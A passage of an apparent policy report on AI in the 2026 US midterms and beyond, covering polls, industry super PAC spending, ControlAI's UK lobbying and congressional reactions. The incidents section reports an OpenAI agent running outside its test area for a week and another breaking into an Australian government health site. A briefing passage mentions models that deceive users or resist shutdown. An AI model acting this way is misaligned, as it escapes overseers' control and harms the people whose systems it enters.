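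Poll questions about urgency measure something between opinion and priority. In May 2026, 40 percent of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent said it was very urgent. But the pollsters didn't tell respondents what else Congress would have to put off, so a voter could consider AI regulation urgent and still want Congress to deal with gasoline prices first.

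Few voters choose AI when they can pick only one issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. The magazine argues that this is still a big increase from 2024, when hardly anyone would have chosen them. It also notes that the top concern in the poll was the cost of living, which could include anger about data centers if people blame them for higher electricity bills.

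Single-choice results can also change quickly. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that 27 percent of likely voters named the economy as their top issue in July 2026, down 11 points in a month. Immigration followed at 16 percent and health care at 13. An issue at 3 percent could rise several places after a serious accident, but it would still need to overtake concerns that most people experience every month.

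The November exit poll asked about priorities in two ways. One question asked voters to pick a single top issue. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists the answers as the economy (39 percent), democracy (32), immigration (14), health care (8), foreign policy (4) and crime (3). These add up to 100 percent, so AI can't have been among the choices, and voters who cared most about it had to pick something else. The other question asked voters to rate five issues separately, including AI.

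| How the question worked | Answer | Share of voters |
|---|---|---:|
| Rate five issues (exit poll) | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| Rate 16 issues (Pew Research Center) | AI is very important to my vote | 44% |
| Rate five issues (exit poll) | AI and data centers were crucial | 23% |
| Pick one issue (NBC News) | AI data centers are the most important issue | 3% |

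The 23 percent who called AI crucial are the best available estimate of the voters who gave it serious weight, though many of them must have called other issues crucial too. A campaigner could quote the first row to argue that AI decided the election, and an opponent could quote the last row to dispute that.

### What the exit poll can show about votes

The research firm SSRS conducted the exit poll for the Associated Press and several television networks. It interviewed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, mostly between October 22 and November 3, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). CNN, CBS, NBC and Fox shared this survey, so similar results from different networks don't confirm one another.

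AI came last of the five issues that voters rated. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reports that 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, compared with 89 percent for the cost of living, 74 for the Iran war, 73 for immigration enforcement and 56 for AI and data centers. The average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues.

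It isn't clear how many of these voters were thinking about AI itself. Townhall labels the item "AI & data centers", but Boston 25 News calls it "AI data centers". Under either label, a voter concerned only about noise from a nearby data center could have called it crucial.

Voters who called the issue crucial supported Democratic candidates for the House by 66 percent to 31. Since they made up 23 percent of the electorate, their votes contributed

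23 × (0.66 − 0.31) ≈ 8 percentage points

to the Democrats' national margin. In other words, about 15 percent of all voters called AI crucial and voted Democratic, while 7 percent called it crucial and voted Republican.

AI did not necessarily gain the Democrats eight points, because we don't know how the same people would have voted if AI had not been an issue. AI could have produced all eight points only if these voters would otherwise have split evenly between the parties. In that case, about 17.5 percent of them, or 4 percent of the electorate, switched from Republican to Democrat because of AI. If only 1 percent of these voters switched, AI moved the national margin by less than half a point.

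Much of the Democratic lead in this group could exist without any voters switching, because Democrats care more about AI. If the two parties had equal numbers of voters and Pew Research Center's percentages applied, Democrats would make up 54 / (54 + 34), or 61 percent, of the voters who thought AI was very important, and Republicans 39 percent. If that group were 23 percent of the electorate, it would give the Democrats a margin of about five points even if AI had not changed any votes. The Democrats' general lead in 2026 would then account for part of the remaining three points. This calculation can't rule out that AI had already drawn some voters to the Democrats before Pew interviewed them.

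Other evidence from the exit poll suggests that AI changed few votes. Voters were split on which party would handle AI better, so they had little reason to choose a party on that basis. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters also had stronger reasons than AI to vote against the party in power. CBS News (2026) describes the election as clearly a referendum on President Trump, and voters who thought the economy was bad supported the Democrats.

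The best counterargument comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults. The researchers who ran it report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that people who opposed local data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 percent to 25. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects the larger number of Democrats among them.

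Even so, the survey can't show which attitude came first. Trump spoke strongly in favor of data centers during the campaign, so voters who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centers as well. Researchers could test this better by interviewing the same people several times over a year and checking whether those who became worried about AI later changed parties. They could also show randomly chosen voters a candidate's position on AI and compare their choices with those of voters who hadn't seen it.

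Reason also reports that Democrats whose ads emphasized data centers tended to do worse than those whose ads didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centers too, so voters saw little difference between the candidates on the issue. A limit on AI development would likewise win candidates few votes if it became popular enough for both parties to adopt.

### Data centers on the ballot

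Opposition to data centers has had clear results in local votes. In November 2026, 41 data center measures were on ballots, and most proposed bans, moratoriums or stricter zoning. They included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Kansas on a type of battery storage. Opponents of data centers suffered two defeats according to Reason, but only one according to Talking Points Memo.

These votes are better evidence of opinion than a poll, because they had legal consequences. But they don't show how high voters rank the issue, because a voter can reject a data center and then vote for any candidate on the same ballot, without having to weigh the issue against the economy or immigration. Most voters also had no such measure on their ballot, and those who did probably lived where opposition was already organized.

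Opposition to data centers is widespread elsewhere too. In the August survey, 65 percent of adults opposed building them in their communities, as did majorities of Democrats (76 percent), independents (67 percent) and Republicans (52 percent). In the states it examined, CBS News found that majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas opposed new local data centers.

According to Pew Research Center, 61 percent of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centers nearby, including 43 percent who dislike this a lot, while 8 percent like it. Among voters who support Republican candidates, 44 percent dislike such leaders, 14 percent like them, and 42 percent don't mind either way. Supporting a local data center therefore looks riskier for a legislator than opposing one.

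Local opposition to data centers doesn't show that legislators would take a political risk by opposing a development limit. Residents know where a data center will be built and who approved it. Its effects are, in R. Douglas Arnold's terms, early and close to home, whereas the training run that a limit would prevent might take place in another state.

### What people are worried about

The August survey asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centers. The most common reason was environmental damage, which 28 percent of respondents mentioned. One respondent feared that a data center would drain the region's water. Another 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, including noise and the look of the buildings, while 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry and 10 percent mentioned higher utility bills.

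The magazine Reason, by contrast, describes electricity prices as voters' main concern about data centers. The 10 percent figure may understate how much people worry about their bills, because some respondents in the quality-of-life group also mentioned energy. Still, respondents gave reasons connected with the buildings far more often than reasons connected with AI. The two are not completely separate, since CBS News found that people who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data center.

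A development limit would do little about data centers, since companies would still need them to run existing models. At most, it might slow the growth in demand for electricity and water. Legislators could lower electricity bills more directly by making data centers pay for new power lines, and local zoning is a better way to reduce noise.

A limit could prevent more capable models from taking over work that current models can't do, but it wouldn't stop employers from replacing people with models already on sale. A younger worker whose occupation still depends on skills that AI lacks might therefore gain a lot from a limit, while someone who had already lost a job to an existing system would gain nothing.

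Parents' worries about chatbots are about products children can already use. A cap set above the capabilities of existing models would not change those products, including any that give children harmful advice or encourage them to depend on a machine for company. Age checks and product safety rules would address these problems without restricting frontier development.

A development limit most directly addresses the concern that humans will lose control of AI, but the polls measure that concern poorly. The 13 percent in the August survey who distrusted AI and its industry included people who only wanted better regulation before large-scale deployment. The 71 percent who thought AI was developing too fast might have been thinking of jobs, schools or electricity bills. To find out how many voters want a limit for the reason its sponsors give, a pollster would have to ask them separately about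 AI escaping human control and how much that matters to their vote.

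## Industry money and the 2026 American elections

Two networks funded largely by the AI industry spent more than $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections. One of them spent heavily to defeat a legislator who had written a state AI law. This resembles the invented race described earlier, in which a campaign group spent $2 million against a legislator who had voted for a development limit. Few candidates in 2026 campaigned on a development limit, so the results mostly show what happens to politicians who support milder rules.

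### Two networks and their model

Both networks rely on super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. The group supports Democrats through an affiliate called Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

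Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Anthropic has restricted at least $20 million of this to educating the public about AI policy. Public First supports disclosure rules for frontier developers and export controls on chips, and it opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards.

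None of these aims is to limit AI development. A candidate could accept Public First's support and still vote against a ban on superintelligence. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) points out that the networks also disagree less than their campaigns suggest. Leading the Future accepts some regulation, and Carson would let a comprehensive federal law override state laws.

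Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built a large fund, attacked candidates who favored strict rules, and supported friendly ones in both parties. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that the crypto industry spent over $130 million on the 2024 general elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Congress later passed a major crypto bill that the industry wanted. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had advised Fairshake.

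But few Americans own cryptocurrency, as Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, whereas anger about AI was already growing in both parties. A politician who gave in to Leading the Future might therefore upset many voters, which was unlikely for one who gave in to Fairshake.

### How much they spent

Published totals range from $29 million to about $117 million because they cover different dates and groups. The table compares totals from HR NEWS (2026), Stan, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

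| Who counted | Dates | What the total covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenSecrets | To mid-June | AI super PACs in congressional races | $43.3 million |
| The Intercept | All primaries | The two networks | $50.7 million |
| Newsweek | Before election day | Pro-industry groups' support for candidates | $29 million |
| Tech Influence Watch | Whole cycle | All AI super PACs in House and Senate races | $79 million |
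| NDTV Profit | Whole cycle | The two networks, partly from their own figures | $117 million |

Newsweek's total is low because it covers only one side and appears to leave out money spent against candidates. The highest total adds at least $54 million from Leading the Future to $63 million from Public First. The $63 million is Public First's own figure, and federal records account for much less of it. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Subtracting that from The Intercept's total leaves about $23 million for Public First, which had spent only another $1.1 million on the general election by late October. The rest of the $63 million, about $39 million, probably includes advertising by the nonprofit and transfers to other groups, such as $3 million for a committee that supported Scott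 Wiener, the author of California's AI safety law.

The two sides were fairly evenly matched. At the end of June, CNBC reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million and Public First $20 million. A candidate attacked by one network could therefore hope for help from the other.

### Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's transparency law for frontier AI developers. Bores was running for the Manhattan congressional seat held by Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the June primary would almost certainly decide the winner.

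By the summer of 2026 Leading the Future said that it supported the RAISE Act, a transparency law. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded lawmakers to weaken the law's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before she signed it. The network spent about $8 million against Bores, and according to CNBC it opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of such spending was to send a message to other candidates.

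An early advertisement claimed that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. The network also criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company with contracts from ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had quit over those contracts, though he kept some Palantir stock until January 2026, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir. The attack had little to do with AI policy and seemed aimed at Manhattan Democrats who disliked Trump's immigration policy.

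HR NEWS puts the spending against Bores at $8.2 million and Public First's spending for him at $13.2 million, though some later reports put Public First's spending at about $15 million. A super PAC funded by the crypto investor Chris Larsen also spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores. AI money therefore favored Bores overall, but a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting Bores's main rival, fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher.

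Bores lost on June 23. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent, Bores had 35 percent, and Jack Schlossberg was third with 11 percent.

The simplest explanation is that Bores lost because of the industry's money. He lost by 4.1 points, so the attacks would have had to move a net of just over 2 percent of all voters from him to Lasher to decide the race, which is plausible for $8 million of advertising.

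But the attacks may have helped Bores. According to Weigel, he was far from the lead when they began, and they let him present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared. Just before the vote, Michigan Public judged that the many ads, mailers and texts had mainly raised his profile. Public First's money would have raised it too, so his strong second place doesn't show that the hostile ads backfired.

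Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Hochul, Bloomberg and Nadler endorsed him, and Bloomberg's support alone was worth more in advertising than Leading the Future's attacks. These advantages might have produced his four-point win even if the AI networks had stayed out. No published evidence separates their effect from that of the networks' spending. Doing so would require polling before and after each wave of advertising.

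The defeat, whatever its cause, was not a vote against AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about the issue could support either leading candidate. Legislators could still conclude that an outspoken sponsor of AI rules attracts millions of dollars in attacks that a quieter supporter avoids.

The attack also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after strong objections from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

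### The retreat after the primaries

Both networks spent much less once the primaries were over. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million available. Public First had spent nothing until a few days earlier. According to HR NEWS, The Intercept found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

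The Intercept concluded that the industry cut back because it had seen how the public felt about data centers and AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to UA.News, however, Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought money there did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI policy.

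Public First supports the stricter rules that most voters say they want, so its similar retreat suggests that unpopularity was not the whole reason. But voters who distrust AI companies might also object to a network that Anthropic helps fund. Both networks could reasonably have expected their money to have more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known.

### South Carolina, Colorado and Michigan

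The industry spent more supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than any other general-election candidate. Graham had taken over the seat in July after her brother, Lindsey Graham, died. American Mission and a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers," and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

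*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Carson as saying the result shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". The result clearly shows that industry money could not save a Republican in trouble. It is weaker evidence that data centers caused Graham's trouble, because she was new to the Senate and Democrats also won surprising victories in Texas and Kansas. A better test would compare her vote with that of other Republicans on the same South Carolina ballot.

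Manny Rutinel campaigned in Colorado's 8th district on having championed AI laws in the state legislature, and won with help from Public First. This is closer to the reward a sponsor of AI rules would hope for, although Rutinel was also running as a Democrat in an exceptionally good year for the party.

Abdul El-Sayed, now senator-elect for Michigan, went further, releasing an AI platform during the primary campaign and saying he was not afraid of retaliation from AI companies. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* describes the platform as a push for regulation and public ownership. His victory shows that a candidate can propose a much stronger measure than transparency and still win a competitive state. But public ownership would not in itself stop the government from building larger models.

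Candidates did not always side with the industry groups that supported them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who later endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

### What the win records can show

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These records are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future often chose candidates who were going to win anyway. In Texas it spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Republicans whom Trump had endorsed. Both won more than half the primary vote and avoided a runoff, so neither race was close. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes similar support for frontrunners in Louisiana and Oklahoma.

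A group that backed 48 candidates, each with an 85 percent chance of winning without its help, could expect about 41 wins (48 × 0.85 = 40.8) even if its money had no effect. According to Transformer, Public First chose races with less certain outcomes, at least early in the year. That would lower its win rate but give its money more chance of changing the results.

The results are also hard to read as a verdict on AI because most of the ads don't mention it. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after American Mission's network spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. Voters who saw only ads like these could not reward or punish a candidate's position on AI.

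The national swing to the Democrats explains many of the other results. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. A proper comparison would need more candidates and have to account for how Republican each district was.

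That swing can't explain why Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. UA.News reports that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favors strict AI rules, spent more than $1 million on campaigns against Gomez and a Montana Republican, and another $300,000 supporting Gonzalez-Torres. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate had endorsed Gomez but spent no money on him. His defeat may have had other causes, but it gives Democrats in safe seats a reason to worry about looking too friendly to the industry.

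### Whether AI safety won

Campaigners for AI regulation saw the election as a clear victory. Carson called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, calls data centers, AI and technology billionaires the election's biggest losers. Merchant's evidence includes the near-total success of local measures against data centers and an analysis finding anti-technology or anti-data-center ads by Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. But *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation, reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. The measures are therefore weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

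There is also little evidence that AI decided who went to Congress. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, under 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). After the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also called the effect on congressional results unclear, even though the center had good reason to claim a victory.

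Campaign professionals nevertheless behaved as if the issue could win votes. Hashim and colleagues report that AI and technology ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime. In almost half of the key battleground races, the Democrats' House campaign committee included AI or data centers in the messages it posted for outside groups to use. These messages focused on Republicans who had voted for tax breaks for data center developers, an issue more closely related to household bills than to superintelligence. Unusually, one Montana ad featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

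Even a small group of voters can influence an election if they care enough about an issue. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which can swing elections even though most voters have never ranked them among their top five issues.

The election gave legislators less reason to fear industry money. A well-funded network lost its most prominent general-election race, and in its one celebrated victory, the candidate it opposed lost to another supporter of AI safety. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's spending.

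That may be true of transparency rules and data centers, but the industry has not yet fought an election over a development limit. The companies could afford a much larger campaign if they thought a limit might pass. Leading the Future's $54 million was about a third of the $166 million that Fairshake spent in the same elections. Bores told NOTUS that even $100 million is like a venture capital investment for donors whose returns could be in the trillions. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028.

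## What has moved individual legislators

Legislators can learn from election results which positions are safe, but those results don't explain why a legislator starts to worry about superintelligence. Campaigners try to persuade legislators in private meetings, and researchers send them information. A series of security breaches in the summer of 2026 also made the subject hard to avoid. Most of the evidence on these influences makes it hard to distinguish legislators who changed their minds from those who already agreed.

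### How ControlAI recruits parliamentarians

ControlAI started approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. An evaluation by lgonza and a co-author describes the campaign as a five-step funnel. Staff write to politicians they have never met and brief those who agree to a meeting. They then ask each politician to sign a campaign statement, speak publicly about the danger from AI, and act in Parliament, for example by sponsoring an amendment.

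García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's briefings for lawmakers, describes the meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentarians were often surprised to hear that AI systems that deceive their users or resist being shut down were not programmed to do so. One interrupted to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." ControlAI now suggests next steps earlier in the conversation. García Martínez found that a politician's party made less difference to a meeting than personal background, such as knowledge of computer science or a child who works in technology.

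The statement mentions the risk of human extinction, and staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign it. The first ten or so signatures came slowly. The total then grew roughly in line with the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. García Martínez also credits outside events, including the spread of sexualized deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate.

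By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and its campaign had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 were MPs or peers, split almost equally, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did the parliamentary work. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5 percent signed afterwards.

The meetings can't account for all the signatures. Even if all 160 had been first meetings with uncommitted politicians, a rate of 48.5 percent would have produced only about 80 signatures, leaving about 45 from people who signed before a meeting or without one. According to the evaluation, more than 10,000 emails from constituents produced five to ten signatures. Many of the others may have come through colleagues.

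### Whether the briefings changed minds

Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose all this, and nothing suggests they miscounted, but they had reasons to interpret the figures favorably.

A bigger problem is that the evaluation has no control group. Nobody knows how many of the same politicians would have signed if ControlAI had just emailed them the statement. ControlAI could find out by emailing the statement to the next 60 uncommitted politicians who agree to a meeting, then briefing a random half immediately and the rest three months later. The difference in signatures between the two halves just before the later briefings would show what a meeting adds.

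Politicians also chose whether to accept a meeting, and those who make time to hear about human extinction are probably more open to the subject than the rest. ControlAI approached every British lawmaker, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, about 108 of them to MPs, peers or their staff, or roughly one for every 13 members of the two houses. If the 48.5 percent rate applied to all members, ControlAI could expect about 700 signatures from Westminster alone, which is hardly plausible.

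Experiments on other kinds of lobbying also show why a high sign-up rate is not enough to establish that ControlAI's briefings persuaded legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports null effects from four field experiments in two American state legislatures, despite the common belief that lobbyists influence legislators' positions. Those experiments didn't concern superintelligence, and signing a statement is easier than changing a position on a bill, so they don't show that the briefings failed.

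The evaluators reply that ControlAI must have been the main cause, because legislators elsewhere had not acknowledged the danger in such numbers. They found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the California congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the campaign. This is good evidence that ControlAI produced the signatures, but weaker evidence that it changed what the signatories believed, since legislators in other countries may have stayed silent because nobody had asked them to sign anything.

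### What a signature commits a politician to

Politicians who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* call on Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful AI, but they do not call for a ban on superintelligence. A Labour MP who signs it is asking a Labour government to keep a promise, which is much easier than opposing the government.

People who want Britain to build more AI can also support the statement. Baroness Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, wants superintelligence formally recognized as a security threat. But she also counts "serious and significant investment" in British AI as part of success, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. Such investment is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, though perhaps not with a low cap on training compute.

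The evaluators nevertheless classify the request for a signature as demanding, because signing publicly commits a politician to somewhat controversial regulation in a technically complex field. But the statement doesn't specify what the regulation should be, and fewer politicians took the later steps. The evaluators count 20 public statements on extinction risk that resulted from the briefings, and 11 MPs sponsored the amendment on emergency shutdown powers. The letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers backed Sobel's bill is the best sign that support for regulation can turn into support for a ban, but it isn't clear how many of them ControlAI had briefed.

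The evaluation also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, similar to the People's Pledge, which recruited 87 MPs in a year to call for a referendum on leaving the European Union. But speed may not be the most important measure. The Big Ask, a climate campaign that began in 2005, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which the evaluators consider a low-commitment step. About 200,000 people also wrote letters for the campaign, more than 100 organizations joined its coalition, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI has shown that a small team can collect signatures quickly, but it has not shown that signatures can replace this kind of public pressure.

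### Who meets the ministers

While ControlAI was meeting backbenchers and peers, AI companies were meeting ministers, who decide government policy. Using official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry about AI, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the industry meetings, about five a week, and none with ControlAI. Industry voices outnumbered all others at the department by 8.7 to 1.

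The two sets of meetings aren't directly comparable, because ministers have to disclose theirs and ordinary MPs don't, so companies may also have met backbenchers without leaving any record. Ministers have good reasons to meet an industry they may regulate, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. But the companies have had regular access to ministers, who can refuse a ban, while ControlAI has mostly persuaded people who can ask for one. This imbalance matters because a British government can usually stop a private member's bill.

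### An experiment with 7,300 emails

Sending information takes less work than arranging meetings, and it is easier to test. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some versions told a story about AI, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the controls only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each version emphasized either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition as an example of a story.

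The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Stories worked at least as well as expert information, raising engagement by 34 percent over the control email, compared with 28 percent for expert information. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

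These are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 offices that got the control email had engaged (an invented figure), 128 per 1,000 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the stories. If only ten had engaged with the control email, each treatment would have added about three offices per 1,000.

A click shows only that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, opened a link, not that the legislator read the material, believed it or voted differently. Part of the increase may also have come from the links themselves, since a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting than a think tank's website. None of the emails asked legislators to support a limit on development. The experiment is good evidence about how to get legislators' attention, and it suggests that a vivid case works at least as well for this as a technical summary.

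### What surveys of legislators leave out

Surveys could show more directly what legislators believe, but the best available one is old. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the results of a survey sent to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices answered, or about 2 percent. Even if these had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, and legislators who answer a survey on AI probably care about it more than most. The survey also ended months before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show what legislators think of today's models.

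Jacobson and colleagues found broad support in both parties for AI policy, including some kinds of regulation. They also studied how legislatures in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. The parties cooperated more easily while neither was identified with the issue, and less easily as lobbyists organized and the debate moved from mild measures to stronger ones. A development limit is about as strong a measure as a legislature could consider, so early agreement on AI is probably a poor guide to how the parties would vote on one.

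No recent published survey seems to have asked legislators about superintelligence or a ban. *Regulating AI* (2026) examines reports by state AI committees and compares the risks they discuss with those in the research literature. It notes that little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI. A committee's report can show what its members agreed to publish, but not how strongly any of them felt about it.

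Members of Congress described their fears about AI at a roundtable in April 2026, before the summer's incidents. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) reports that one worried about federal employees giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI-generated pornography of real people, and a third about models that might refuse on moral grounds to let the military use lethal force. All three problems could arise with existing models, and a cap on future models would leave those in place.

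### The incidents and the resignations

The security breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 gave legislators more vivid cases. In the most alarming one, an OpenAI agent had reportedly been outside the test area for a week before the company noticed, according to Ahmed. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website in June. OpenAI had notified Australia on September 10 by writing to a department's general email address, according to Global News.

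These cases showed that AI models could cause damage their developers didn't intend, and that a developer might take weeks or months to notice or report it. They did not show that any model was close to superintelligence. Albanese's response was also narrow. He set up a task force to review how Australia handles cyber incidents involving AI.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In public posts, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.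 Later that week, Joe Benton said he was leaving his safety job at Anthropic, and Josh Engels said he was leaving his at Google.

The resignations revealed little about any particular AI system. They mattered because they made public the fears of some of the people building these systems, and a legislator can less easily dismiss a warning from them than the same warning from a campaign group. But in a television interview reported by Mint's *They want to slow down*, Coxon suggested letting the leading laboratories regulate themselves while Congress worked out a long-term framework, rather than asking for a ban. Coxon's reason was that the laboratories' leaders sincerely wanted to slow down.

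### How Congress responded in September

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. But the senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of the person making them.

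The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was already negotiating a safety bill with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Sources close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The senators discussed requiring developers to show that they were taking reasonable precautions and to let government auditors test their products (Reuters, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). They also considered letting the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court, but none of these measures would have stopped a company from building one.

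Other members used the moment to promote bills they already had.

| Proposal | Before Coxon resigned | Development limit? |
|---|---|---|
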